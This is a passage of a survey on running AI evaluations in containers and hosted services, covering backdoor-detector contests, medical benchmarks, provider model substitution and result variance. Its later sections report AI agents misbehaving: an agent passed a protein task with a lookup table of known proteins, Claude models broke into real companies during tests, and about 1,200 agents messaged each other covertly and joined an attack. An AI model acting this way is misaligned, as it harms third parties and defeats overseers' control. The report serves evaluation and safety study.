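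One series of contests had collected more than 150 programs on TIRA, and 16 teams submitted software to another in 2015. Hanbury and colleagues take the second figure as evidence that switching to TIRA did not put participants off, but they give no figure from an earlier year for comparison.

Both sides have to trust the platform's operator, because it holds the programs as well as the data. In VISCERAL, a contest for software that analyses medical scans, the organisers took over participants' virtual machines for the final test. They later worked with participants to run the same programs on unlabelled scans and combined the answers into new reference data. This helped research, but a company that submitted a secret model for one test might object to its reuse. Hanbury and colleagues warn that reusing submitted code raises legal questions that don't arise in ordinary contests.

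Participants also complained that they had to install their software a second time and that some cloud machines lacked the graphics cards they needed. MATLAB, a common research tool, often has to contact a licence server, which is impossible on a closed network. Participants in VISCERAL felt a loss of control because they could not look at the data. If a program fails only on the test data, its developers may not find out until the contest is over. The organisers then have to help by hand, since only they can see what happened.

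### Models against attacks in the Adversarial Vision Challenge

In the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, submitted programs competed with each other. Some participants submitted models that recognised objects in small photos. Others submitted attacks, which altered each photo as little as possible to make a model misclassify it. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) set out the rules before the competition, so it describes what the organisers planned and not how well the plan worked.

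For a model $m$ and a photo $s$, let $\hat{s}_a$ be the altered photo that attack $a$ finds. The model's score is

$$\text{score}(m) = \underset{s}{\text{median}}\; \min_{a}\, \lVert s - \hat{s}_a \rVert_2$$

where the minimum covers the five best attacks. A higher score means that even the best attack had to change a typical photo a lot.

Participants submitted Docker images, or code from which the organisers could build one. The organisers planned to put each pair of model and attack in its own network, where the two could communicate only with each other and only through a narrow interface. The attack could send the model up to 1,000 images of its choice for each photo and would get back only the model's final decision. After that, the interface would return an error, so neither participant controlled the limit.

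A model that stored the images it received could have recognised an altered photo as a near copy of an earlier one and repeated its earlier answer. It would then have seemed to resist attacks without being any better at recognising objects. The rules therefore required models to process each image separately and always give the same answer to the same image. The organisers also planned to test whether decisions depended on earlier inputs.

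Restarting the container before each query would have erased its memory, but the rules allowed a model up to 100 seconds to start, so 1,000 queries on a single photo could have taken 28 hours. Testing for memory is much faster, though it detects only models that use their memory in the sequences the organisers try. A host could test a language model similarly by asking the same questions in a different order, if it turned off random sampling.

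The organisers also limited reuse of the test. Each participant could submit once a day in each track. Of the 4,500 secret test photos, 4,000 were for intermediate rounds and 500 were reserved for the final. Finalists had to publish their code, so outsiders could check the winners without relying on the organisers, who ran the machines, knew the photos and calculated the scores. A company that wants to keep its weights secret could not accept the publication rule.

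### How detectors reached the TrojAI test machine

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which research teams built software to detect backdoors, which the report calls trojans. A detector estimates the probability that somebody has put a backdoor in an AI model. To test the detectors, the organisers trained 19,264 AI models, about half with backdoors.

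NIST, the US standards institute, ran the detectors on its own machines because the programme's goal was automatic detection. If the teams had received the test models, they could have supervised their software more closely, but they might also have solved some cases by hand.

NIST chose Singularity (renamed Apptainer during the programme) over Docker. Unlike Docker's usual setup, Singularity does not need administrator rights to run a container. It also packs the whole image into one file, which is easy to copy and archive.

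A submission went through these steps:

1. The team uploaded its container to Google Drive and shared it with NIST's account.
2. About every ten minutes, NIST's test software looked for new files there.
3. The host reserved a virtual machine, copied the container into it and started the detector on the secret models.
4. When the job ended, the host copied the results to its own storage and released the virtual machine.
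5. The test software calculated the scores, updated a public web page and uploaded logs and plots to Google Drive, where only the submitting team could see them.

NIST used this indirect route because its policy allowed no incoming connections, which meant the test machine had to start all communication itself. NIST also disabled the network that led to the internet while a container was running.

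NIST did not inspect the containers before it ran them. Each team had to name a contact at its institution for NIST to call if the software did anything unusual. The technical protection came mainly from the virtual machines, because Singularity containers share a kernel with the machine they run on. Each virtual machine had its own graphics card, ten processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. Detectors running at the same time therefore competed only for the capacity of the computer's internal connections, which made their running conditions more equal.

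This setup made debugging slow. If a container failed to start, the team had to fix, rebuild and upload it again. They then waited up to ten minutes for NIST's software to find it and, after the run, up to another ten for the status and logs to appear. NIST added "smoke test" machines, which ran new containers briefly on a few models from the public training set. Teams could find most installation errors there without using the secret models.

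The teams had to trust NIST with their detectors and Google with the copies on its servers. NIST relied on its own isolation, which Reese and colleagues describe but do not report trying to break. A detector could in principle have leaked details of the secret models by writing them to the logs. Teams could also have learned about the test from their scores, and the organisers looked for signs of this.

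### What TrojAI found about overfitting

Each round of TrojAI normally had three sets of models. These are the numbers for the round of February 2021, which tested detectors on image classifiers:

| Set | Models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 1,007 | Teams could download these and develop detectors on them |
| Test | 288 | NIST ran every submission on these and published the scores |
| Holdout | 288 | NIST ran only the best detectors on these during the round |

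After the round, the analysts ran each detector on all three sets. A detector that had memorised the public models would do much better on Train than on the other two. If a team had extracted information about the test set through repeated submissions, its detectors would do much better on Test than on Holdout.

The analysts measured errors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives probability $p$ to the correct answer for a model, its loss on that model is $-\ln p$, and the analysts averaged this loss over all the models. A detector that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69. To meet the round's target, a team needed a loss of 0.345 or less, which a detector would reach by always giving the correct answer a probability of 71%.

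The detectors often overfitted the public models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on Train but poorly on both secret sets. Its fifth did worse on Train but better on the secret sets, and beat the round. Without the secret sets, the fifth submission would have looked worse than those earlier ones.

Reese and colleagues found no detectors that did significantly better on Test than on Holdout, and concluded that the teams had not fitted their detectors to data from the test runs. Their evidence is limited to graphs for three teams in one round, but a separate analysis of 14 detectors from two of those teams supports this conclusion. In that analysis, the set a model came from was estimated to change a detector's accuracy by only about 0.2%. NIST also restricted how often teams could submit, mainly to avoid overloading its machines, but nobody tested how much this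 helped.

NIST made the Test and Holdout sets in the same way, so comparing results on the two might not reveal that a detector had learned some quirk of NIST's method. The analysts therefore also ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors for December 2020 did well on that round but poorly on August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors became more general, and those it submitted in February 2021 also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

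Detectors also sometimes reported a backdoor when a model was just badly trained, and these false alarms were a major issue throughout the programme. NIST tried to make its models accurate and hard to fool without a backdoor, but the false alarms continued. In later rounds, it inserted backdoors into existing trained models. This changed the weights only slightly, which made some kinds of detection easier. Keeping the test models secret could not correct for these problems. A good score was therefore stronger evidence that a detector worked on models made NIST's way than that it would find a real attacker's backdoor.

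### MedPerf sends models to hospitals

TIRA and TrojAI each gathered their test data in one place. Hospitals often cannot share patient data even with a neutral host, so a test on data from many hospitals has to run at each of them. MedPerf, which the non-profit MLCommons coordinates, distributes containers for this purpose. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds. The first converts a hospital's data into a common format and checks their quality, the second holds the model, and the third compares the model's answers with the hospital's labels.

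MedPerf's containers are in ordinary registries such as Docker Hub. Its central server stores only records of where to find each container, how to verify it and which models have run on which datasets. It holds no code or patient data. A committee defines the test and approves the models and datasets that take part. Hospital staff use MedPerf's client program to download, verify and run the containers, which can run without an active network connection. Afterwards, the hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them.

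This protects patients well but leaves the model's owner exposed, because the hospital is both evaluator and host operator and receives a working copy of the model. In 2023, model protection was still in development. Karargyris and colleagues planned to support hardware attestation and checks that nobody had altered the client program. In the meantime, they relied partly on standard terms of use, which could forbid hospitals from reverse-engineering a model. They hoped such terms would also replace individual data agreements, which can take several months to negotiate.

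Readers of the results have to trust the hospitals too. A hospital could run an altered model, edit the scores or withhold a result that made it look bad. The committee can find missing scores by comparing the results with the list of approved datasets, but it can't detect false scores this way.

When an owner will not release a model, Karargyris and colleagues suggest using a container that forwards the data to the owner's server. The hospital would then have to open a network connection and send patient data out, which MedPerf otherwise avoids. They argue that some commercial services guarantee compliance with privacy law. That may satisfy a hospital's lawyers, but a contract would be protecting the data rather than the container.

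MedPerf's first pilot studies provide little evidence about trust between institutions, because the "data owners" in two of them represented public datasets. Users liked the system's versatility but complained about sparse documentation and minimal error logs. The committee received so little information about datasets that it had to inspect each pairing of model and dataset by hand.

### The FeTS challenge in 32 institutions

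The largest trial of MedPerf was the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, in which models had to outline brain tumours on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 41 models on 2,625 test cases from 32 institutions on six continents. Five of the models were new submissions, and the other 36 came from an earlier contest that used central data and had only 570 test cases.

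Participants submitted Docker containers. Some institutions' IT departments did not allow Docker, so the organisers converted every submission to Singularity. They ran each one on a few training cases, checked its memory use and running time, and then released it to the institutions. The owner's original digest cannot identify the converted file, so the owner has to trust the organisers' conversion or sign the new file.

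According to Karargyris and colleagues, the challenge demonstrated MedPerf's "scalability and user-friendliness". The organisers' account supports scalability better than user-friendliness. Setting up the software took several weeks, even though they had tried it at a few institutions first. They fixed most problems through log files, e-mails and video calls, and communication slowed them down more than computing did. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a machine with one graphics card, or about 75 seconds per model and patient.

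A container still depends on the hardware and drivers of the machine that runs it. The base image that the organisers recommended for new submissions ran at every institution, but some of the older models they had converted did not work with the local graphics cards. Five institutions could run only some of the models, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking.

To score a model, the organisers compared the area $\hat{Y}$ that it marked with the area $Y$ in the reference labels, using the Dice coefficient:

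$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|Y \cap \hat{Y}|}{|Y| + |\hat{Y}|}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the areas do not overlap. The best model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions, but the model failed badly on some patients, including some at institutions that had contributed training data. Average scores differed much more between institutions than between the top models, so a test at one institution could have given a misleading picture of performance across all of them.

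The reference labels in the test data also contained errors. After the challenge, 16 institutions were able to share data on 1,201 patients. One of the organisers examined the labels by eye and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%). Some labels were empty, and others marked blood as tumour. Excluding these cases did not change the results significantly. But the organisers could not inspect the labels for more than half of the test cases, because those cases stayed with their owners.

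Sorting the cases by how well a strong model's answer matched the label helped to find label errors. The worst-matching 20% contained 54% of the cases with major errors. A hospital could run this check itself and have an expert review the worst matches, without sending any scans away. The check would still miss almost half of those cases, and it could flag a correct label when the model was wrong.

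Many labels also started as the combined output of three earlier models, which experts at each institution then corrected. Where the experts left mistakes in place, a new model that made the same mistakes would have gained points. Zenk and colleagues did not measure this effect. Their finding that models did worse at some institutions is solid, but they often could not find out why, because the scans and patient details stayed at the hospitals.

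### ReproBAIT's separate scorer

More recent services also have to test agents that write and run their own code. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild AI tools used in biology. The UK's AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the test. Each agent received training data and either the abstract or the full text of a scientific paper, and had 12 hours on one graphics card to build a working tool.

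The agent worked in a sandbox without internet access. The test data and scoring code were in a separate pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit. The agent could measure its progress with tools the researchers supplied, but it never had access to the test data. At the end, the separate pod ran the agent's tool and scored it. The researchers reported each score as a percentage of the original tool's score, so 100% meant that the copy was as good on that measure.

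This separation was meant to discourage cheating, and it did keep the test data away from the agents, but an agent could still score well without doing the task. One task was to rebuild RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein shapes. The scorer counted the shapes that looked as if a real protein could fold into them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% over three attempts with the full paper, and about the same over three with only the abstract. But in all six attempts it had built a lookup table of known proteins instead of a tool that generated new ones. Between 86% and 98% of its shapes were nearly identical to entries in a public protein database.

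The agent could copy real proteins without breaking out of the sandbox or seeing the answer key. Real protein shapes pass a test of whether a protein could fold that way, and the scorer did not deduct points for copying. The researchers discovered the copying by comparing the agent's shapes with the database, and flagged the scores in their results.

Another agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, reached 60% in its best attempt at the same task. Nearly all the shapes in that attempt lacked beta sheets, a common structure in proteins, whereas 98 of 100 shapes from the original tool had them. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suspect that shapes without sheets are easier to fold, which would have inflated the score.

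Closing the network also could not remove what the models had learned in training, and the code for RFdiffusion3 and ProteinMPNN, another of the tools, was public. The researchers had a language model search the agents' transcripts for signs of recall, and they compared the agents' code with the originals. They found moderate evidence of memorisation, which varied between agents, but could not tell how much it contributed to the scores.

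The researchers' reporting makes up for some of this. They emphasise each agent's best attempt, because someone who wanted to copy a tool would probably try several times and keep the best result. They also publish all three scores, so readers can see that Claude Opus 5 scored 60% on its best attempt but 7.4% and 1.1% on the other two. Readers still have to trust that the researchers ran both pods as described and reported every attempt.

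## Measurements of registries, model services and repeated runs

TrojAI and ReproBAIT had staff who looked after each container. Elsewhere, companies keep images in registries that may be unmonitored, and sell access to models on servers that customers never see. Researchers have scanned such registries, tested whether hosted models are the ones their providers name, and rerun the same software to measure how much the results vary.

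### Open registries and leaked keys

A registry that holds an unreleased model should at least require a password. In *Silent Sabotage*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser scanned the public IPv4 internet and found 8,817 supposedly private registries that anyone could access without one. They judged that 6,259 of these (71%) also accepted uploads, so an outsider could have replaced images as well as copied them. They contrast 480 AI-related images "this year" with none in 2023, so the scan probably dates from 2024 and may not describe today's registries.

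Oliveira and Fiser examined 3,579 registries in more detail and extracted 1,453 different AI models. Almost half were in ONNX, a format for moving models between software tools, which has no built-in signature. Some models came from companies that sell face recognition and traffic enforcement systems to cities. In a mock-up, they showed how an attacker could download a container image holding such a model, change the model's weights and upload the result.

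They used each server's replies to different types of web request to infer whether it would accept an upload. They uploaded nothing to the real registries, so individual results could be wrong. An independent researcher whom they cite did upload harmless images, and succeeded at 3,719 (81%) of the only 4,569 open registries found. The two counts differ by a factor of almost two, but both studies suggest that most open registries accept uploads. Neither shows how many images attackers have altered.

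Open downloads are a bigger problem for an evaluation than replaced images. A laboratory that requests an image by its digest will reject a replacement, but it can't take back weights that a stranger has already copied.

Owners who share an image deliberately can also reveal secrets by accident. Dahlmanns and Decker (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, analysed 337,171 images from Docker Hub and 8,076 private registries and found secrets in 8.5% of the images, or about 29,000. They counted 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets, which give programs access to online services. They also found 275,269 servers on the internet that identified themselves with one of these private keys. Every container started from an image contains the keys in that image, which may explain why there were more servers than keys.

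The survey is three years old and covers all kinds of software, so the rate for images with AI models could be higher or lower. A model owner can search its own image for keys before sending it, but the search needs to include the earlier layers, where deleted files remain.

### A statistical test for hosted models

When a model runs on somebody else's servers, an evaluator has no image to hash but can compare the model's answers with those of a genuine copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this that later audits have used:

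1. Choose some prompts, say 25, and collect ten answers to each from the hosted model and ten from the genuine copy.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Do this for all pairs.
3. Average the counts for pairs from the genuine copy ($\bar{k}_{PP}$), pairs from the hosted model ($\bar{k}_{QQ}$) and mixed pairs ($\bar{k}_{PQ}$).
4. Calculate the discrepancy:

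$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but two answers from different sources agree at only 10. Then $D = 12 + 12 - 20 = 4$, whereas two identical models would give about zero. To check whether 4 could be due to chance, the evaluator pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and calculates $D$ again. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give 4 or more, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

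Gao and colleagues first tried the test on alterations they made themselves, such as storing the weights in fewer bits or adding a hidden watermark to the text. With ten answers per prompt, the test detected these alterations with a median probability of 77.4%. It always detected the substitution of a different model, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three quarters of the hardest swaps.

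They then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted both the full-precision weights and the usual sixteen-bit version as genuine, but 11 endpoints still gave answers that differed from both. The answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

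A positive result does not prove that the provider switched models. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own system prompts, software and temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and usually don't document these choices. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measures how well one newer audit distinguishes a switched model from changed settings. The audit flagged a different model in 78% of trials and a small change of temperature in only 8%. However, it also flagged the right model in 61% of trials when only the reasoning effort had changed, and in 60% when the temperature was zero. A laboratory that gets a positive result should therefore ask the provider about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

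### How a provider could pass

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. The simplest way is to serve a quantized copy of the model. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their eight-bit copies, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Ordinary benchmarks did little better. The larger Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its eight-bit copy scored 77.8%.

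A provider could also serve the copy for only some requests. When 20% of the answers came from an eight-bit copy, Gao and colleagues' test rejected the mixture about as often as it would reject a genuine model by chance. For smaller models, Cai and colleagues detected the eight-bit copy less than 20% of the time even without mixing, far below the original paper's results. Cai and colleagues used random splits to judge significance, which can make the test less sensitive, but Gao and colleagues found similar trends with that method, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

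A provider that recognises a well-known test question can send it to the genuine model and send all other requests to a cheaper one. Comparing answers to those test questions would not reveal the substitution. An evaluator could write new questions that resemble ordinary use, but a provider might still notice the same customer repeating them.

Log-probabilities are more sensitive to changes in the weights than text is, but the provider decides whether to release them, and they vary slightly between graphics cards and software versions. Other work uses evidence that providers still expose. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent picks in fixed situations, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) relies on the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show. *DiFR* (2025) discusses a stricter approach in which the auditor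 and the provider share the starting value for the random choices. The auditor can then check individual answers instead of overall patterns, but needs the provider's cooperation.

### Resold models in published research

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audits services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Customers use them because the official services are expensive or unavailable in their country. Starting from papers at two conferences in 2024, the researchers found 92 projects that called language models over the internet, 21 of which used such a reseller. They then followed the addresses in these projects' code and identified 17 resellers and 187 papers that had relied on them.

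They tested eight models at each of three resellers, 24 endpoints in total. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of questions to each endpoint and finds the reference model with the most similar answers. At 11 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At two of the three resellers, the endpoint advertised as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4, an open model with nine billion weights.

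Saving money doesn't explain every mismatch. In four of the eleven cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would rarely gain from that, so these cases may be errors by LLMmap or careless routing. Zhang and colleagues estimated the error rates on six endpoints that they had set up themselves:

| Test | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
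|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

Only three of the six served a substitute, which is too few to represent everything a real reseller might do.

In the most worrying result, LLMmap matched all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the right model, but those versions answered only about 37% of the questions correctly on a test of medical knowledge, compared with 84% for Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. A laboratory that had tested the model through one of these resellers would have reported less than half of its actual score, even if it had checked the model's identity first.

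At one reseller, the model sold as GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two score almost the same on a set of difficult science questions (45% and 43%), but they score 14% and 3% on competition mathematics. A customer who checked only the science score would probably not have noticed the difference.

Zhang and colleagues compared the resellers with the official services, so their audit could not have detected an official service that ran the wrong model. For a closed model, outsiders have no other reference. A neutral host could provide one by keeping the image from an evaluation. It could then run that image and compare the answers with those of the owner's public service. This would give some evidence about whether customers get the model that the laboratory tested, but only for the questions asked and the day of the comparison, since the owner could change the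 service afterwards.

### Rebuilding an image from its recipe

An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on a finished image could ask for its Dockerfile (the text file with the build instructions), rebuild the image and compare the digests. Debian's packages usually pass this kind of check, but container images seldom do.

Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 public software projects with a Dockerfile and could build images from 1,123 of them. Each image was built twice on the same platform, and only 30 pairs (2.7%) were identical. Replacing the build times with a fixed date made another 209 pairs match. The other 884 (78.7%) still differed, often because the build had left logs or temporary files in the image. In one attempt to reproduce an official image for the Go programming language, two of the five layers differed from the published ones, by nine bytes and two bytes.

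Such differences are mostly harmless, which makes the check weak. If four out of five untampered images fail it, a failure is almost no evidence of tampering.

Container images become harder to rebuild as time passes. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 builds that had succeeded in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still worked, and none produced the original digest. The researchers could compare the rebuilt image with the original in 1,116 cases, and all file contents matched in only four. They could list the software packages for 1,096 pairs, of which 70 had identical package versions. In half of these pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

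Changed versions are more serious than changed timestamps because they can alter what the software does. Malka and colleagues used different hardware and newer versions of Docker at a later date, so their design can't separate the effects of these three changes. They found that following common advice, such as fixing package versions, made only a small difference.

Both studies cover software in general, and an image that contains a large model might behave differently. But an evaluator who wants to repeat a test in two years should store the image itself, because the Dockerfile may no longer produce the same software.

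### MHub's reference outputs

A stored container image can still fail on a different machine, as some older models in the FeTS challenge did. *MHub.ai* (Nürnberg, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform with 30 containerised medical imaging models, each with public sample scans and the outputs it should produce from them. The platform's software checks for such failures by running a model on its samples and reporting missing files, changed values and, for models that outline organs or tumours, the Dice score between the new and expected outlines. A digest check would fail if the outlines differed by one pixel, whereas the Dice score shows how large the difference is.

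The platform publishes a model only after it passes this test. Passing shows that the container works on that machine for those scans. Nürnberg and colleagues acknowledge that the samples may not reflect the variety of real patients. The test also wouldn't stop a dishonest owner, who could build a container that detects the public scans and returns stored answers. It is still an easy precaution, and a neutral host could run a similar test before an evaluation so that a broken installation isn't mistaken for a weak model.

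### Same weights, different answers

A reference test for a language model would need more tolerance, since the model's answers can change from one machine to another. Because graphics cards round numbers, the same question often produces different answers even with greedy decoding, which should be deterministic because the model always picks the most likely token.

In BF16, a common sixteen-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a card adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. The order of addition can depend on the type of card, the number of cards sharing the work, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together).

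In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show how this can change an answer. At one point in a model's reply, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run with the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The model therefore chose a different word, which could change everything it wrote afterwards.

To measure the effect on scores, they ran four models in 12 configurations, using either two or four cards of one of two types, with three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across these configurations, in percentage points. FP32 is a more precise, 32-bit format. The first two models write out long reasoning before they answer.

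| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 points on AIME'24 amount to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30. MATH500 has 500 problems, and gains and losses on individual problems largely cancel out. All four models are small by current standards, and the experiment can't show how much the scores of the largest models would change.

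FP32 almost eliminates the variation but takes twice as much memory. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. The company Thinking Machines Lab has another solution, which makes the order of addition independent of the batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), this slows the main calculations by about 20%, and the results still depend on the type of GPU. The paper proposes a method that gives identical results across GPU types.

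Until such methods are common, two honest laboratories can start the same image and get different transcripts. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to hosted versions of two open models, using greedy decoding, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies. A mismatch between transcripts is therefore poor evidence of tampering unless both sides used the same cards and batch size. A host can record these settings along with the image's digest.

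### Memory limits and agents' scores

The machine matters even more when the model is an agent, because the programs the agent runs need memory and processor time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. It recommends memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit.

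Under the strict limit, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often because the system stopped the container after a brief spike in memory use. With three times the recommended resources, this fell to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. With no limit, errors fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher than under the strict limit. Most of this gain came from raising resources beyond the threefold setting, which let agents use methods that needed a lot of memory. In one task, some models begin by installing a large collection of statistics software. Under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code, while a model that does the mathematics from scratch can succeed.

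Since only the limits changed, the experiment gives good evidence that they caused the difference. The result is less certain for other companies' models, because Anthropic saw similar trends in some of them but did not test them rigorously. The effect also depends on the test. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, where agents repair software, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

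Hard resource caps still help make runs comparable, but a cap set at exactly the expected need penalises runs for harmless spikes. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each container a set amount of resources and stopping it only when it reaches a higher limit. For Terminal-Bench, a limit of three times the recommended amount removed most of the errors without significantly changing the score.

Infrastructure trouble can also change which problems count toward a score. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, because of such trouble. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could range from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

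### A three-point lead

According to Anthropic, the top models on such leaderboards are often only a few points apart. Suppose that under the same strict limits, model A would score 60% on Terminal-Bench and model B 63%. A's owner tests it without limits, gains the 6 points that Anthropic measured, and reports 66%. An outside laboratory tests B under the strict limits and reports 63%. A would then appear three points better than B, although it scores three points lower under the same limits. If both testers had used between one and three times the recommended resources, the shift would have been less than 2 points, and B would still have led.

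That calculation ignores luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models. They found that a score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt they counted. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If it were 1.5 for both A and B, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of

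$$1.5 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$$

points, and luck alone could easily move the gap by 4 points in either direction. With ten runs of each model, this would shrink to about 1.3 points, which is enough to confirm a three-point lead. But repeating the runs would not correct the 6-point advantage from unequal limits, because every run would include it.

Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than 3 points with scepticism until the testers have documented and matched their configurations. A neutral host could document and match the containers that agents work in. But if the models run on their owners' servers, the host can't control how quickly they answer, and slow replies can make an agent run out of time. Anthropic noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on such servers, but has not measured the effect.

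## Incidents and audits in which contained evaluations gave bad evidence

Unequal memory limits can change a score by a few points. Several evaluations in 2025 and 2026 had more serious problems. Some lacked a control that the testers relied on. In others, the controls worked, but the test they preserved contained a mistake.

### Networks left open by mistake

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into an invented company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the environment. Anthropic believed, and told Claude in the prompt, that Claude was in a simulation without internet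 access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the machines did have internet access.

In the first incident, the invented company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, in about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

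These runs were poor evidence of how Claude would have done in the intended test. If Claude couldn't reach the simulated target, a failed run may have reflected a fault in the environment, and success against a poorly protected real company is little evidence that it could have broken into the simulated one. Anthropic did not report how it had scored the six runs or whether it had corrected any published results. Six runs would hardly change an average over thousands, but Claude could also have used the open connection in other runs without breaking into anything, for instance to look something up. Those runs could have affected scores too, and Anthropic's July account does not give their number.

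Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its reviewers found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised continuous monitoring of transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on its suppliers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, also lists a temporary halt in training and organisational changes. Anthropic acknowledged that someone should have checked every route to the internet beforehand. A host can do this with little effort by starting the same container with a harmless program that tries to connect to outside addresses, and refusing to load the model if any attempt succeeds.

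Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and missed a break-in. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found another set of runs with internet access. One of these contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. All four had happened in environments from the same supplier, and neither Anthropic nor the supplier had noticed the open connection before July.

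### Agents that found each other

OpenAI had a different kind of failure in the same month, after launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the sandboxes all fetched software packages from one internal server that was not designed to isolate its users from one another.

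METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this server to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

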